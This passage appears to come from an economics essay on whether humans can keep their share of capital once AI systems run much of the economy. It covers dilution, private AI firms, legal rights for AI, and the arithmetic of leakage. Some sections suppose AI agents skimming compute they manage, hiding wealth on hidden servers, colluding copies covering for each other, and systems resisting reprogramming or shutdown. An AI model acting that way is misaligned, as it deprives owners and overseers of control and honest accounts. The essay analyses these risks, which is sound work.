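### Whether an obedient AI can keep up

Dai objected that people make many mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, so an AI that obeys its user even when the user is wrong will do worse than one that does not, especially if unaligned systems are there to exploit the mistakes. Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that the opponent is getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another AI that just tries to win.

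Christiano replied that the user would not be giving narrow orders such as starting a car company. The order would be more like an instruction to make money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. If the user expects rivals are gathering more useful resources, an agent that understands this will gather those resources too. Even an agent that knew nothing about its user's goals should at least pursue whatever is useful for a wide range of long-term goals.

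Dai still doubted that the two kinds of AI could plan in the same way, because an unaligned AI works towards a definite final goal, while an AI that follows its user's near-term wishes has none. Christiano answered that this is where the assumption comes in, since it holds only if good plans for a long-term goal can be translated into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. They did not reach agreement.

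For investment, Christiano's reply seems adequate, because increasing the value of a portfolio is a very clearly defined goal. But the reply relies on an instruction so broad that the owner decides very little. If she vetoes every investment she does not understand, she will earn less, but if she never vetoes anything, she depends entirely on the agent's loyalty. Measures that help humans earn equal returns (premise 3) can therefore make it harder for them to keep control through ownership (premise 5).

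### When competitors can destroy what they compete for

Taylor's proof depends on a fixed total. Dai later constructed a game to show what can happen when the total can change. Two players, A and B, compete, and at most one can win. Each values their own victory at 3 and a loss for both at 0. A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0.

A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. The button gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, and if B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

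On B's turn, pressing would be worth 1.8 to B and passing 1.5, so B would press. A can foresee this, so A values passing at only 1.2, because it would give B a 60% chance of winning. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins without pressing the button. Although B's button is no better than A's and A moves first, A loses because A cares whether anything survives. A human owner who would rather leave the world to AI systems than see it ruined is in a similar position.

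How much this matters depends on how close real competition is to having a fixed total. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, the total may be nearly fixed, since few events could destroy the resources of the universe. Dai objects that a large war could destroy or degrade a significant part of them. The possibility of such a war favours whoever is more willing to risk it, even if it never happens.

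A race can also waste resources without changing anyone's share. Suppose two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. In equilibrium, each spends half of their original holding and gets half of the second galaxy. Carlsmith points out that both sides would gain from an agreement to avoid this kind of waste.

No such agreement is possible with what Carlsmith calls a "locust", an agent that only wants to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. People could not expand that fast without destroying what they wanted the galaxy for. Carlsmith leaves open whether such agents are realistic and whether burning resources would really help them spread.

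A more ordinary difference is that some AI systems may not care whether their successors share their goals. Those systems would spend nothing on checking, while human owners would have to pay to make sure that each new generation of AI agents still worked for people.

People do not have to copy a strategy if they can stop it. Christiano points out that a large majority can prevent a minority from doing something bad, and Carlsmith describes constraining the competition as the classic answer. Governments could ban the most dangerous methods or shut down the computers running an AI system that made threats. They would have to notice in time and act together, whereas the symmetry argument does not require human groups to cooperate. Such intervention might preserve the human share even if people earned lower returns than AI systems, but people would then be relying on political and military power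 rather than on owning capital.

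## Whether owners of today's capital would own the new industries

Premise 3 covers new industries too, so it fails if most growth happens inside companies that outsiders cannot buy into. Owners shut out of those companies would fall behind even if their AI agents invested as well as anyone's. Dwarkesh Patel describes humanity's stake in the future partly as equity in an S&P 500 (the index of 500 large American companies) that has grown a thousandfold. People who held that index would be very rich, but their share of all capital would depend on how much capital had grown outside it.

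Beren Millidge gives two reasons to expect the share held by owners of today's capital to fall. The form of capital changes during an economic revolution, and nobody can buy a stake in everything that is about to grow.

### When the form of capital changes

Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, and the families who owned it also ran the government. Industrialists who started with much less overtook these families within one or two centuries, even though the families seemed well placed to make the huge investments that factories, canals and railways needed. Millidge argues that this happened because factories earned higher, though more variable, returns than land, and because a successful factory owner could keep building more of them. AI may likewise create new forms of capital, including some that nobody can name yet. Owning most of today's capital could even be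 a handicap, since moving out of it is costly and outsiders find new assets hard to judge.

Much of people's wealth is in assets whose value AI will do little to raise. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel call a cheap house almost uniquely ill-suited to benefiting from automation. It doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy, and very little of its value is land that might one day hold a robot factory, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If all other capital grew twentyfold while houses kept their value, a family whose only wealth was its house would lose 95% of its share of capital.

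Owners of old capital do not always lose, though. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of whatever complements it. Railways benefited the people who traded goods carried by train more than they benefited railway owners. Owners of power stations may gain from AI in the same way. But the infrastructure that best complements a new technology often belongs to firms founded with that technology in mind.

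An owner can also sell the old asset and buy the new one, but selling in time takes foresight. Once everybody knows farmland is losing its importance, its price has already fallen. The usual advice to investors without foresight is to own a little of everything.

### How an index can rise while its share falls

Suppose all existing firms are worth 100 and an index fund owns all of them. Over ten years their value doubles to 200. Meanwhile, founders start new firms that are worth 300 by the end of the decade. The fund's investors have doubled their money, but they own 200 of the total 500, so their share has fallen from 100% to 40%.

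The new firms then list on the stock exchange, and the fund sells some of its old shares to buy them. It now owns 40% of everything and grows as fast as the market. Buying the new firms at their market price keeps the fund's share from falling further but does not restore what it lost, and if the next decade repeats the pattern, the share falls to 16%. If the investors had funded the new firms early and received half of them for a small sum, they would have ended with close to 70%.

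Millidge thinks early access to new firms is very hard to get. An ordinary index fund tracks today's large incumbents. Nobody can buy a share in every start-up, or even in every Silicon Valley technology start-up. A pension fund can invest through venture capital funds, but then middlemen take a cut at each step. Some of the fastest-growing firms also need little outside money. Many early industrialists began with a small loan for one factory and used the profits to build the next, and successful websites later grew in much the same way.

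Leading AI companies have so far needed enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Rogers (2026), in *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO*. Founders who need that much money have to share ownership with the people who provide it. Founders of smaller firms that use AI to enter other industries may not have to.

### What new shares cost existing shareholders

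Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, measured how far shareholders fall behind an economy that keeps creating new firms and new shares. They compared growth in dividends per share with economic growth in 16 countries between 1900 and 2000. In the seven countries that escaped major war damage, dividends per share grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. In the nine where war destroyed much of the physical capital, the gap was 4.1 points, because rebuilding required so much new investment.

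Their second method used American stock data from the end of 1925 to 2001. If the total value of the market grows faster than the price of an average share, there must be more shares. The total grew 5.49 times as much as the price index, so there were 5.49 shares in 2001 for each one in 1926. This increase is also about 2.3% a year. Straehl and Ibbotson (2017), in *The Long-Run Drivers of Stock Returns*, found a similar pattern for 1871 to 2014 after adjusting for buybacks, in which companies repurchase their own shares. Payouts per share grew in line with productivity, while total payouts grew in line with the whole economy.

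This is weaker evidence about premise 3, and so weaker support for Millidge, than it first appears. Suppose a company worth 100 sells new shares for 20 and buys machines with the money. The old shareholders now own 83% of a company worth 120, so their stake is still worth 100. Their share fell because someone else put in new money, and their return may be as good as before. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* (2025) notes that shareholders with a right to buy new shares first keep their proportion if they use that right in full.

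Dividends can pay for those purchases. The stock returns in Bernstein and Arnott's own data, which assume that investors reinvest their dividends, look very different from the dividend figures:

| Annual growth after inflation, 1900–2000 | Dividends per share | Whole economy | Stocks with dividends reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine countries damaged by war | −1.4% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Seven other countries | 0.7% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
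| United States (one of the seven) | 0.6% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

In 14 of the 16 countries, the holdings of shareholders who reinvested everything grew faster than the economy. In Japan they kept pace with it, and in Italy they fell slightly behind. Before taxes and fees, an American shareholder could have spent about 3.4% of her holdings every year and still kept pace. The "two percent dilution" is therefore mainly a problem for shareholders who spend all their dividends, and is as relevant to premise 2 as to premise 3.

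Dilution has also reversed in some countries. MSCI found that from 2002 to 2025, American companies in its stock indexes bought back more shares than they issued, while emerging markets such as China and Saudi Arabia had persistent dilution. *Net Buybacks and the Seven Dwarfs* (L'Her, Masmoudi and Krishnamoorthy, 2018) found that issuance exceeded buybacks in most markets over the previous two decades. A buyback works like automatic reinvestment, since shareholders who do not sell end up owning a larger part of the company.

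Shareholders might find it harder to keep their share in an AI economy. In the twentieth century, they could spend some of their returns without their share shrinking, because stocks returned about twice as much as the economy grew. If other owners reinvest nearly everything, the economy will grow almost as fast as the return on capital, and shareholders will no longer be able to do this. Writing about the internet boom, Bernstein and Arnott also suggested that rapid technological change could hurt shareholders as war did, because obsolescence destroys the value of equipment "as surely as bombs and bullets". This is a reasonable worry about data centres, whose chips soon go out of date.

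### Innovators and the few firms that matter

Premise 3 faces a more direct threat when gains from an innovation never reach shareholders. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) model this possibility in *Left Behind*. In their model, people who have good ideas keep part of the profit, and they cannot sell claims on ideas they have not had yet. An investor who owned every company would therefore still miss part of the value of each new invention, while bearing the losses on the equipment it made obsolete.

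How much technical progress hurts current owners of capital depends on the kind of progress. Some advances work only in new equipment, which competes with the old. Others make existing equipment and workers more productive, which helps current owners. AI progress includes both kinds. A better chip makes older chips less valuable, but a more efficient algorithm can make existing chips do more work.

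To test the model, Kogan and colleagues estimated the value of new patents from how the inventing company's share price reacted to them. When new patents were worth more, companies invested more, but the stock market as a whole returned less, and inequality of income and wealth rose. In industries where technology advanced quickly, firms with low market values relative to their capital later became less profitable compared with highly valued firms. The estimates leave out private firms and unpatented inventions, which are a large part of Millidge's concern. Investors can partly protect themselves by holding companies with good growth prospects, but in the model this lowers their average returns.

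Very few companies create most of the stock market's gains, so not owning one of them can be expensive. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) examines all 29,754 common stocks in a standard database of listed American shares from 1926 to 2025. Together, these stocks made shareholders $91 trillion richer than Treasury bills, a very safe form of government debt, would have. Just 46 of about 29,000 companies accounted for half of that sum, and 3.7% of companies accounted for all of it, since the gains and losses of the rest cancelled out. The median stock lost 6.9% over its time on the market.

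These odds are poor for someone who picks a few stocks. An index fund does fine as long as it holds the winners, and the American market returned 10.1% a year. But the fund would miss most of a winner's growth if that growth came before the company listed. The chip designer Nvidia alone produced 9.3% of the net gains between 2017 and 2025, or about $4.5 trillion. If it had been private throughout, public shareholders would have missed all of that.

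But new firms as a group do much worse than the famous ones. A fund that could buy every start-up would also own all the failures. Bessembinder finds that the median stock returned an average of 64% per decade in the first six decades of the century and only 6% in the last four, partly because many young, small companies listed in the 1970s and 1980s and did not survive. Outsiders therefore miss less return by not owning start-ups than one would expect from looking only at the famous firms, though nobody knows whether this will still be true when AI systems start the companies.

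### How much of the AI industry the public can buy

Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as proprietary technology. Outsiders struggle to value a secret algorithm, and publishing its details could destroy its value. Large investors can afford to investigate before they buy, so they will pay more than small investors can safely offer. Small new firms also tend to grow fastest while private, largely by taking customers from incumbents.

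Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue. Companies go public partly to raise money from more investors, but they would gain little by selling shares to the general public if a few people held nearly all wealth. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could reverse the trend by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Governments could also make it easier for companies to go public, or tax private firms more heavily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more drastic proposal, which is to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies and regulate them like utilities.

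Two of the largest private companies went public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion and raised about $75 billion (Space Daily, *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes*, 2026), or about 4% of its value. Anthropic followed in November and was worth $1.5 trillion on its debut, according to FitzGerald's *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* (2026). By the time each company listed, earlier owners had already received most of the gains from its growth from a start-up to a trillion-dollar company.

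Ordinary savers still own very little of Anthropic. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), published before the listing, expected only 5% to 7% of the shares to be available to the public at first. Index funds usually weight a company by its publicly available shares, so Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its total-market fund, compared with 1% to 2% if it were weighted by its full value. A saver with $100,000 in the fund would start with $50 to $150 in Anthropic. That amount should rise as founders, employees and early investors sell their shares.

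Some savers could buy shares directly. Anthropic planned to offer up to 20% of the shares in its IPO to individual investors, compared with the usual 5% to 10% (ABC News, *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO*, 2026). Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, and the shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). Anyone who had to wait for trading to begin and bought at the opening price paid 34% more.

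Index rules further delay when index funds buy new companies. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 21 December as a possible date for Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100. The S&P 500 requires at least 12 months of trading and positive earnings, so FitzGerald expects funds that track it to wait until late 2027 at the earliest. At today's growth rates, investors would lose fairly little by waiting a year. In an economy that doubled every month, as Hanson imagines, output would grow about 4,000-fold in that year.

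This matters more to ordinary savers than to humanity's share. The founders, employees and investors who own the rest of Anthropic are people, or institutions that hold wealth for people. When a fund misses the growth of a private company, wealth moves from one group of humans to another, and it leaves human hands only if the insiders are AI systems that own themselves. Index investors also have some indirect exposure to private AI firms, because listed companies own parts of them. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI.

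### What happened to the landed aristocracy

British history is the most detailed test of Millidge's analogy, and landowners there declined more slowly than a brief account suggests. Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth around 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. Total wealth equaled about seven years of national income at both dates, so other assets, such as housing, factories and foreign investments, had replaced farmland.

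The historian W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began. Some had coal under their fields or owned land where cities were spreading. The Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London and remains one of the richest in Britain.

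For most of this time, landowners lost share while growing richer. Farm rents were much higher in the early 1870s than a century earlier, though industry had grown far more. Then railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. British wheat prices roughly halved, and between the mid-1870s and the mid-1890s English farm rents fell by about a quarter on average, with larger falls in the wheat-growing east. Owners who had only farmland became poorer in absolute terms. Owners can therefore lose share for generations while growing richer, then become poorer when a new technology cuts the income from their assets.

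Many landowners could not easily have moved their money from land into the new industries. Families commonly used legal settlements that stopped heirs from selling the estate, and most such heirs had no general power to sell until Parliament granted it in 1882. These settlements protected fortunes from reckless heirs, but they also kept the money in land. Trusts that might keep human saving high in an AI economy could have the same problem if their founders specify which assets to hold. A trust that requires its managers to reinvest but lets them choose the assets would avoid this.

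Some of Millidge's readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Evidence on British families partly supports them. The economists Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that about 70% of a proportional advantage in wealth passed from each generation to the next. At that rate, the descendants of a family 100 times as rich as average would be about three times as rich as average after four generations. Spending, marriage and division among heirs all contributed to this decline, so the figure does not isolate the effect of poor investment.

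The reply also relies on the families who are still visible. England had only 168 peers in 1707, while Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, and a family that lost its estate may no longer be thought of as noble. More importantly, rich heirs show only that owners can lose their dominant position and remain comfortable, as Hanson hoped in 2009 and Millidge also expects for many people. They do not show that the old owners kept a constant share of capital, and nobody thinks Britain's landed families still decide how most of its capital is used.

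### Who would own the new founders

The analogy with the aristocracy is flawed because the industrialists who overtook it were also human, so humanity as a whole owned just as much of the world afterward. The new founders would threaten the human share only if they were not people and they kept the gains.

Trammell and Patel think that automation would instead end the turnover that new founders cause. Today a founder with little money can become richer than the investors who backed the company. Once entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", their profits go to whoever already owns them. Automation would also remove the obstacle in the model of Kogan and colleagues, which is that a human inventor cannot sell all the ideas she will ever have. The owner of an AI inventor could sell shares in everything it will invent. One of Millidge's readers argued similarly that if alignment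 made AI systems reliably serve their owners, people would be like aristocrats entering the Industrial Revolution with loyal industrialists working for them, in proportion to their capital.

This would make premise 3 hold for humanity, though possibly for only a few humans. It depends on alignment and on the legal status of AI systems, and investing well cannot substitute for either. For now, the law favors humans because an AI system cannot own shares.

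If AI founders own themselves, their gains do not return to people. Bernstein and Arnott's dilution figure, 2.3% of the market each year, gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose AI founders received that many new shares without paying for them, and everyone otherwise earned and saved equally. The human share of the market would fall from 99% to 50% in about 30 years. But investors pay for most new shares, so founders would keep only part of that value. If they kept a fifth, the same fall would take about 150 years. Faster technological change would shorten both periods.

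How much of the profit founders keep depends on whether their skills or capital is scarcer. Millidge argues that industrialists got good terms because few people had their skills, while many landowners had land to offer. AI could reverse this, since a developer can run copies of a talented AI entrepreneur on as many computers as are available. Thousands of equally able founders would then compete for the same capital, and its owners could demand nearly all the profit. Capital owners would lose that advantage if a few AI systems kept the best methods to themselves, or if the first successful AI founders saved enough to finance the others.

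## How AI systems could build up wealth of their own

Premise 4 is that no significant wealth goes to AI systems. Whether this premise can hold depends on how AI systems might get capital.

A single windfall would not be much of a threat. Suppose an AI system got hold of $1 million in a world with $500 trillion of capital. If its money grew at 25% a year and human capital grew at 20%, it would need about 400 years to catch up with human capital. A steady income is more dangerous. AI systems could receive one if the law let them earn and own, if they kept part of the wealth they handled for human owners, or if they ran accounts and businesses that no person effectively directs.

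### Legal rights to earn and own

AI systems are property under present law, so whatever they earn belongs to their owners. The best-developed case for changing this is that it could prevent violence. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals from the companies that own them. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner wants to reprogram or replace it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace.

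Salib and Goldstein think ordinary trade could change the payoffs of conflict between people and AI systems. An AI system might supply a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power that it can use for its own goals. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and the prospect of many more deals gives both sides a reason not to fight. But an AI system gains nothing from a deal if it cannot keep the proceeds. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. They think political rights are probably unnecessary. They also think a bare right not to be shut down would achieve little, partly because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable.

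These rights clearly affect premise 4, because a payment in computing power gives an AI system productive resources. Both sides may be richer after the deal, but humans no longer own all the capital. Whether these rights would also make human property safer is a separate question.

Salib accepts that AI systems with property rights might come to own almost everything, but thinks people could still be immensely wealthy by today's standards. He compares humans to South Koreans, who became rich partly by trading with the much richer United States. He also expects people to have something to sell for longer than most forecasters assume. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers might use every chip for that purpose and hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the maintenance better itself.

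The reader replied that developers can build new workers whenever there is work to do, so the system would not have to choose between primes and maintenance for long. Under full automation, machines also do the maintenance more cheaply than people, who can sell only the use of what they own. Salib therefore offers a reasonable defence of human living standards but mostly concedes the point about shares.

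Some supporters of AI property rights argue that people would lose little by granting them if alignment succeeded, since aligned AI systems could give their income to the people they serve. That is true, but premise 4 would then depend on the systems' goals rather than on the law.

American legislators are mostly moving against AI personhood. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill that would add Kentucky to the states that deny AI personhood and would stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

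Argentina's government, by contrast, wants to create a new kind of company for businesses that AI systems operate. President Javier Milei submitted the bill in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These "non-human corporations" could hold assets and sign contracts, and would not need human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

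A Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. The bill had not become law by late September, when *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Pessarini, 2026) quoted experts who worried about who would answer for harm and feared that Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The provision making shareholders optional matters more for premise 4. A company without shareholders has nobody to pay dividends to, so its profits could stay under the direction of the AI systems that run it. Being liable for the company's debts does not give a promoter a claim on its profits.

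### Companies with human owners and AI managers

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise only actions that carried it. The manager could then grant narrower permissions to other AI systems.

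AI systems can copy themselves, split up, merge and vanish, so a court may not be able to tell which one caused some harm. The proposed certificate would address this by connecting each action to an A-corp and its human owners. The proposal would also give AI systems something to lose, because the A-corp would own the computing power they need for almost any goal. A manager that gave broad permissions to systems with different goals could lose that computing power, and badly governed A-corps would eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to pursue coherent goals, generally those of their senior AI managers.

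That makes A-corps easier to deter, but it also creates a problem for premise 4. People would hold legal title to the assets while the managers used them to pursue their own goals. To the extent those goals differed from the owners', the assets would be AI-controlled capital.

An owner who noticed this could take all the assets out as dividends and close the company. But if the A-corp was performing well, Arbel and colleagues think the owner might rationally offer the AI managers a "salary", meaning permission to use some of the assets for their own goals. Roman slaveholders had a similar arrangement, the peculium. The slaveholder legally owned this fund, but a slave managed it and could sometimes use it to buy freedom.

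### What agents keep because nobody can check them

Owners may have to pay such salaries even if the law gives AI systems nothing. An agency rent is what an agent gains above the minimum needed to hire it because its principal (the person it works for) cannot observe or check everything it does.

Suppose an owner wants an agent to negotiate a deal. Careful work costs the agent 10 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 60% of the time. The owner sees only whether the deal succeeds, so she offers a bonus for success. Careful work raises the chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so she must offer about 33 to make it worthwhile. The agent can expect to receive 30 for work that costs it 10, leaving it a surplus, or rent, of 20. If careless work succeeded only 10% of the time, a bonus of 12.5 would be enough and the rent would fall to 1.25. Rents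 are therefore highest when the owner can tell little from the results about how well the agent worked.

An AI agent that earns no wage can still collect a rent, for example by using 2% of the computers it manages for its own projects. This rent builds up into wealth only if the agent can store it. Operators switch off many AI systems at the end of a task, and those systems can carry wealth forward only if they have an account, a hidden server or a successor with the same goals.

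Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano disagreed about how large these rents would have to be to threaten people. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, and some come to seek influence for themselves. Hanson read this as a prediction that agency problems would become severe enough to leave people worse off than they would be without AI. He thought this implausible because economists have studied agency problems for decades and usually find modest rents.

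Christiano answered that ordinary rents would be enough, because humans as a class have never had a rival, and the combined rents of many AI systems would amount to a rival's wealth. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms as long as there is no conflict. Similarly, people could be richer than ever while their share of influence shrank. They would become poorer only if the rival later fought them or competed with them for scarce resources.

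The two agreed that superhuman ability would not by itself make AI systems rich. Hanson pointed out that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and most of the wealth that AI generates could likewise go to the owners of capital, with the exception of rents. Hanson's evidence that rents are modest is a good argument against predictions of sudden impoverishment, but it does not show that the human share would hold, because AI systems can still erode that share by reinvesting modest rents.

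Rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to check. An owner can judge whether an AI agent has booked the right flight, but she may not know whether it chose the best of 10,000 possible chip designs. As AI systems take over work that people cannot follow, this effect could become very large.

Competition among AI agents works in the other direction. Training a second human expert takes decades, while copying an AI agent takes minutes, so an owner can choose among many candidates and hire the one with the smallest incentive problem. She can also give two copies the same task and compare their results, which makes careless work easier to detect. This helps only if the copies act as rivals. If they share a goal that the owner doesn't, they may cover for each other, and an auction among them would in effect have only one bidder.

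Agency research does not show which effect will be larger. Economists have rarely modelled a principal who is less rational than the agent, and results from one kind of task often do not apply to another. The research also measures what agents extract but not what they do with it afterwards.

### Why owners cannot charge everything AI systems would pay

Beren Millidge identifies another source of leakage, which would exist even if people owned all the capital and acted as a single monopolist. To capture all the gains from AI activity, they would have to charge each AI system exactly what the use of capital was worth to it, which economists call perfect price discrimination.

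Suppose three independent AI systems want to rent identical data centres, which are worth 100, 70 and 30 to them. If the owner has to set a single price, it should be 70. Two systems then rent, the owner receives 140, and the system that values its data centre at 100 keeps 30. A price of 30 would bring in only 90. An owner who knew each system's plans could charge all three the full value and collect 200, but the systems have no reason to reveal those plans.

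In Millidge's account, feudal landlords came close to perfect price discrimination because they knew roughly what each field would yield and tenants had nowhere else to go. They could not do the same to industrialists, who knew much more than any landlord about what a factory would earn. New industries are hard to predict, so Millidge expects AI systems to capture large gains that human owners do not foresee. Competition among owners would increase these gains, since rival landlords would undercut each other's rents.

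The argument depends on AI systems being independent customers who keep whatever they do not pay in rent. A person who owns both the data centre and the AI system that uses it need not guess what the system would pay, because she already receives the whole profit. Price discrimination is therefore a problem mainly once AI systems can own property or have escaped their owners. Even then, identical AI systems with the same plans would bid the rent up to nearly the full value unless they colluded.

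### Money and businesses that nobody directs

Some wealth might pass out of human ownership without anyone deciding to give it away. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a newsletter that software writes, sends out and charges for. If the record of who owns it disappears, the software can keep collecting subscriptions and paying its bills. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised the related case of AI agents that create other agents without being told to. He suggests that nobody would own the new agents, which could earn money, rent servers and pay for their own improvement.

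An ownerless business might even have an advantage. Fagan gives the example of tax-filing software that pays no tax because nobody can find its owner. It could charge less than identical software with a known owner and gradually take over the market. A person might also renounce ownership and have the software secretly pass the profits back. In that case, humans have not really lost the wealth, because that person still benefits from it.

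AI agents with digital wallets can already move money, negotiate terms and enter transactions without human intervention, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), but existing US law does not hold the agents legally responsible. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) considers this combination of autonomy and lack of legal responsibility the main problem with such wallets.

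A cryptocurrency wallet separates legal ownership of money from practical control over it. Whoever knows the wallet's key can spend what is in it. If an AI agent has the only copy of the key, a court may rule that the money belongs to the agent's operator, but the operator still cannot move it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern made a similar point in 2014, when he observed that payment systems could let accounts deal with each other using a passcode, without naming a person or company on either account.

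Fagan argues that old property rules can bring such software back under human ownership. If someone can trace an AI agent to its creator, the creator should own it and its earnings, just as the owner of a cow owns the calf. If nobody can trace it, it should belong to the first person who captures it, as with a wild animal. An agent on a company's private server would usually go to that company. Capturing an agent in the cloud would mean getting access to its decrypted code. If capturing an agent costs more than it is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

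Fagan also explains that legal personhood would not solve the problem, because an AI system that could own property and owe tax might create untraceable agents and have them send it their profits, as a human tax evader might.

These rules would recover a good deal of wealth from software that its owners have lost. They seem less useful against a capable system that is hiding, since someone must find and decrypt it before they can apply. It may be easier to stop businesses from supplying the electricity and computers it needs. Under the scheme in *How to Count AIs*, businesses would have to check an AI agent's registration before dealing with it, much as banks check their customers. Arbel and colleagues want this check to be compulsory because many businesses would prefer not to look closely at a paying customer. A hidden system could still find hosts in countries without the rule, or pay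 a person to act for it.

### How fast a small leak adds up

Millidge claims that if newcomers receive even 1% of the value created in each round of growth, human ownership would eventually be diluted to almost nothing. The newcomers enter the next round as owners, so the incumbents' share shrinks geometrically. This is mathematically correct, but the speed of the dilution depends heavily on how much the newcomers receive and how long a round lasts.

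Suppose people own all capital at the start, all capital earns a return r, and a fraction λ of the return on human-owned capital leaks to AI systems. Everyone reinvests everything. Total capital then grows at r, while human capital grows at (1 − λ)r. After t years,

human share = exp(−λrt)

With a leak of λ, the human share halves every 1/λ doublings of the economy. That is every 100 doublings for a leak of 1% and every two for a leak of 50%.

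If energy use per unit of capital stayed at today's level, then after about 13 doublings the economy would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 44 it would need the Sun's whole output.

| Part of the return that leaks | Doublings until humans own half | Years at a 25% return | Human share after 13 doublings | Human share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 277 | 91% | 74% |
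| 5% | 20 | 55 | 64% | 22% |
| 10% | 10 | 28 | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 1% | under 0.0001% |

With a 1% leak, people would therefore lose about a quarter of all capital before the economy used the entire Sun. That loss is substantial, but much smaller than the near-total dilution that Millidge describes. A 10% leak would come close to that dilution.

Millidge does not say how long a round is, only that faster growth makes rounds shorter. If AI systems took 1% of all human capital in each round, rather than only 1% of the new returns, the human share would halve after 69 rounds. In an economy that doubled every month, 100 doublings would take just over eight years.

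AI systems could easily keep more than 1% of the owners' returns. If a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, AI agents that keep 1% of the revenue take 5% of the owners' return. Hedge funds have traditionally charged 20% of profits on top of an annual fee. Part of that pays for costs and skill, but if AI managers kept 20% of all returns beyond their running costs, the human share of wealth would halve by the time total wealth had doubled five times.

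Millidge thinks incumbents probably receive less than half of new value today, which would imply a leak above 50%. That seems too high for AI systems that remain property, because the newcomers in Millidge's comparison are human founders, who have scarce skills and a legal right to their profits. A leak that large would be more plausible if the law made AI systems independent and a few of them kept the best methods to themselves.

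The formula also assumes that AI systems never spend anything. If they spend 20% of the return on their own capital on goals that produce nothing, and take 1% of the return on people's capital, the human share settles at 95%. If they take 10%, it settles at 50%. It falls towards zero only if the percentage they take is at least as large as the percentage they spend.

### Taxes, caps and bans

Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry that A-corps would gradually disempower people. They point out that without A-corps, the profits of automation might go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. This tax might do less damage than a tax on human workers, since AI systems may not value leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors or let A-corps grow only after they had proved trustworthy.

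Taxation is a better defence of humanity's share than the comparison with AI companies, which is weak because people own those companies. Suppose a government takes 20% of the return on AI-controlled capital and invests it for people, while AI systems reinvest the rest. The human share then settles at the tax rate divided by the sum of the tax rate and the leak, which is 95% with a 1% leak, 67% with a 10% leak and 29% with a 50% leak. If people spent the revenue instead, their share would settle at 95% with a 1% leak and 50% with a 10% leak, but would keep falling towards zero with a 50% leak. A tax can therefore make up for a modest leak indefinitely, as long as the government can find the capital and remains willing to tax it.

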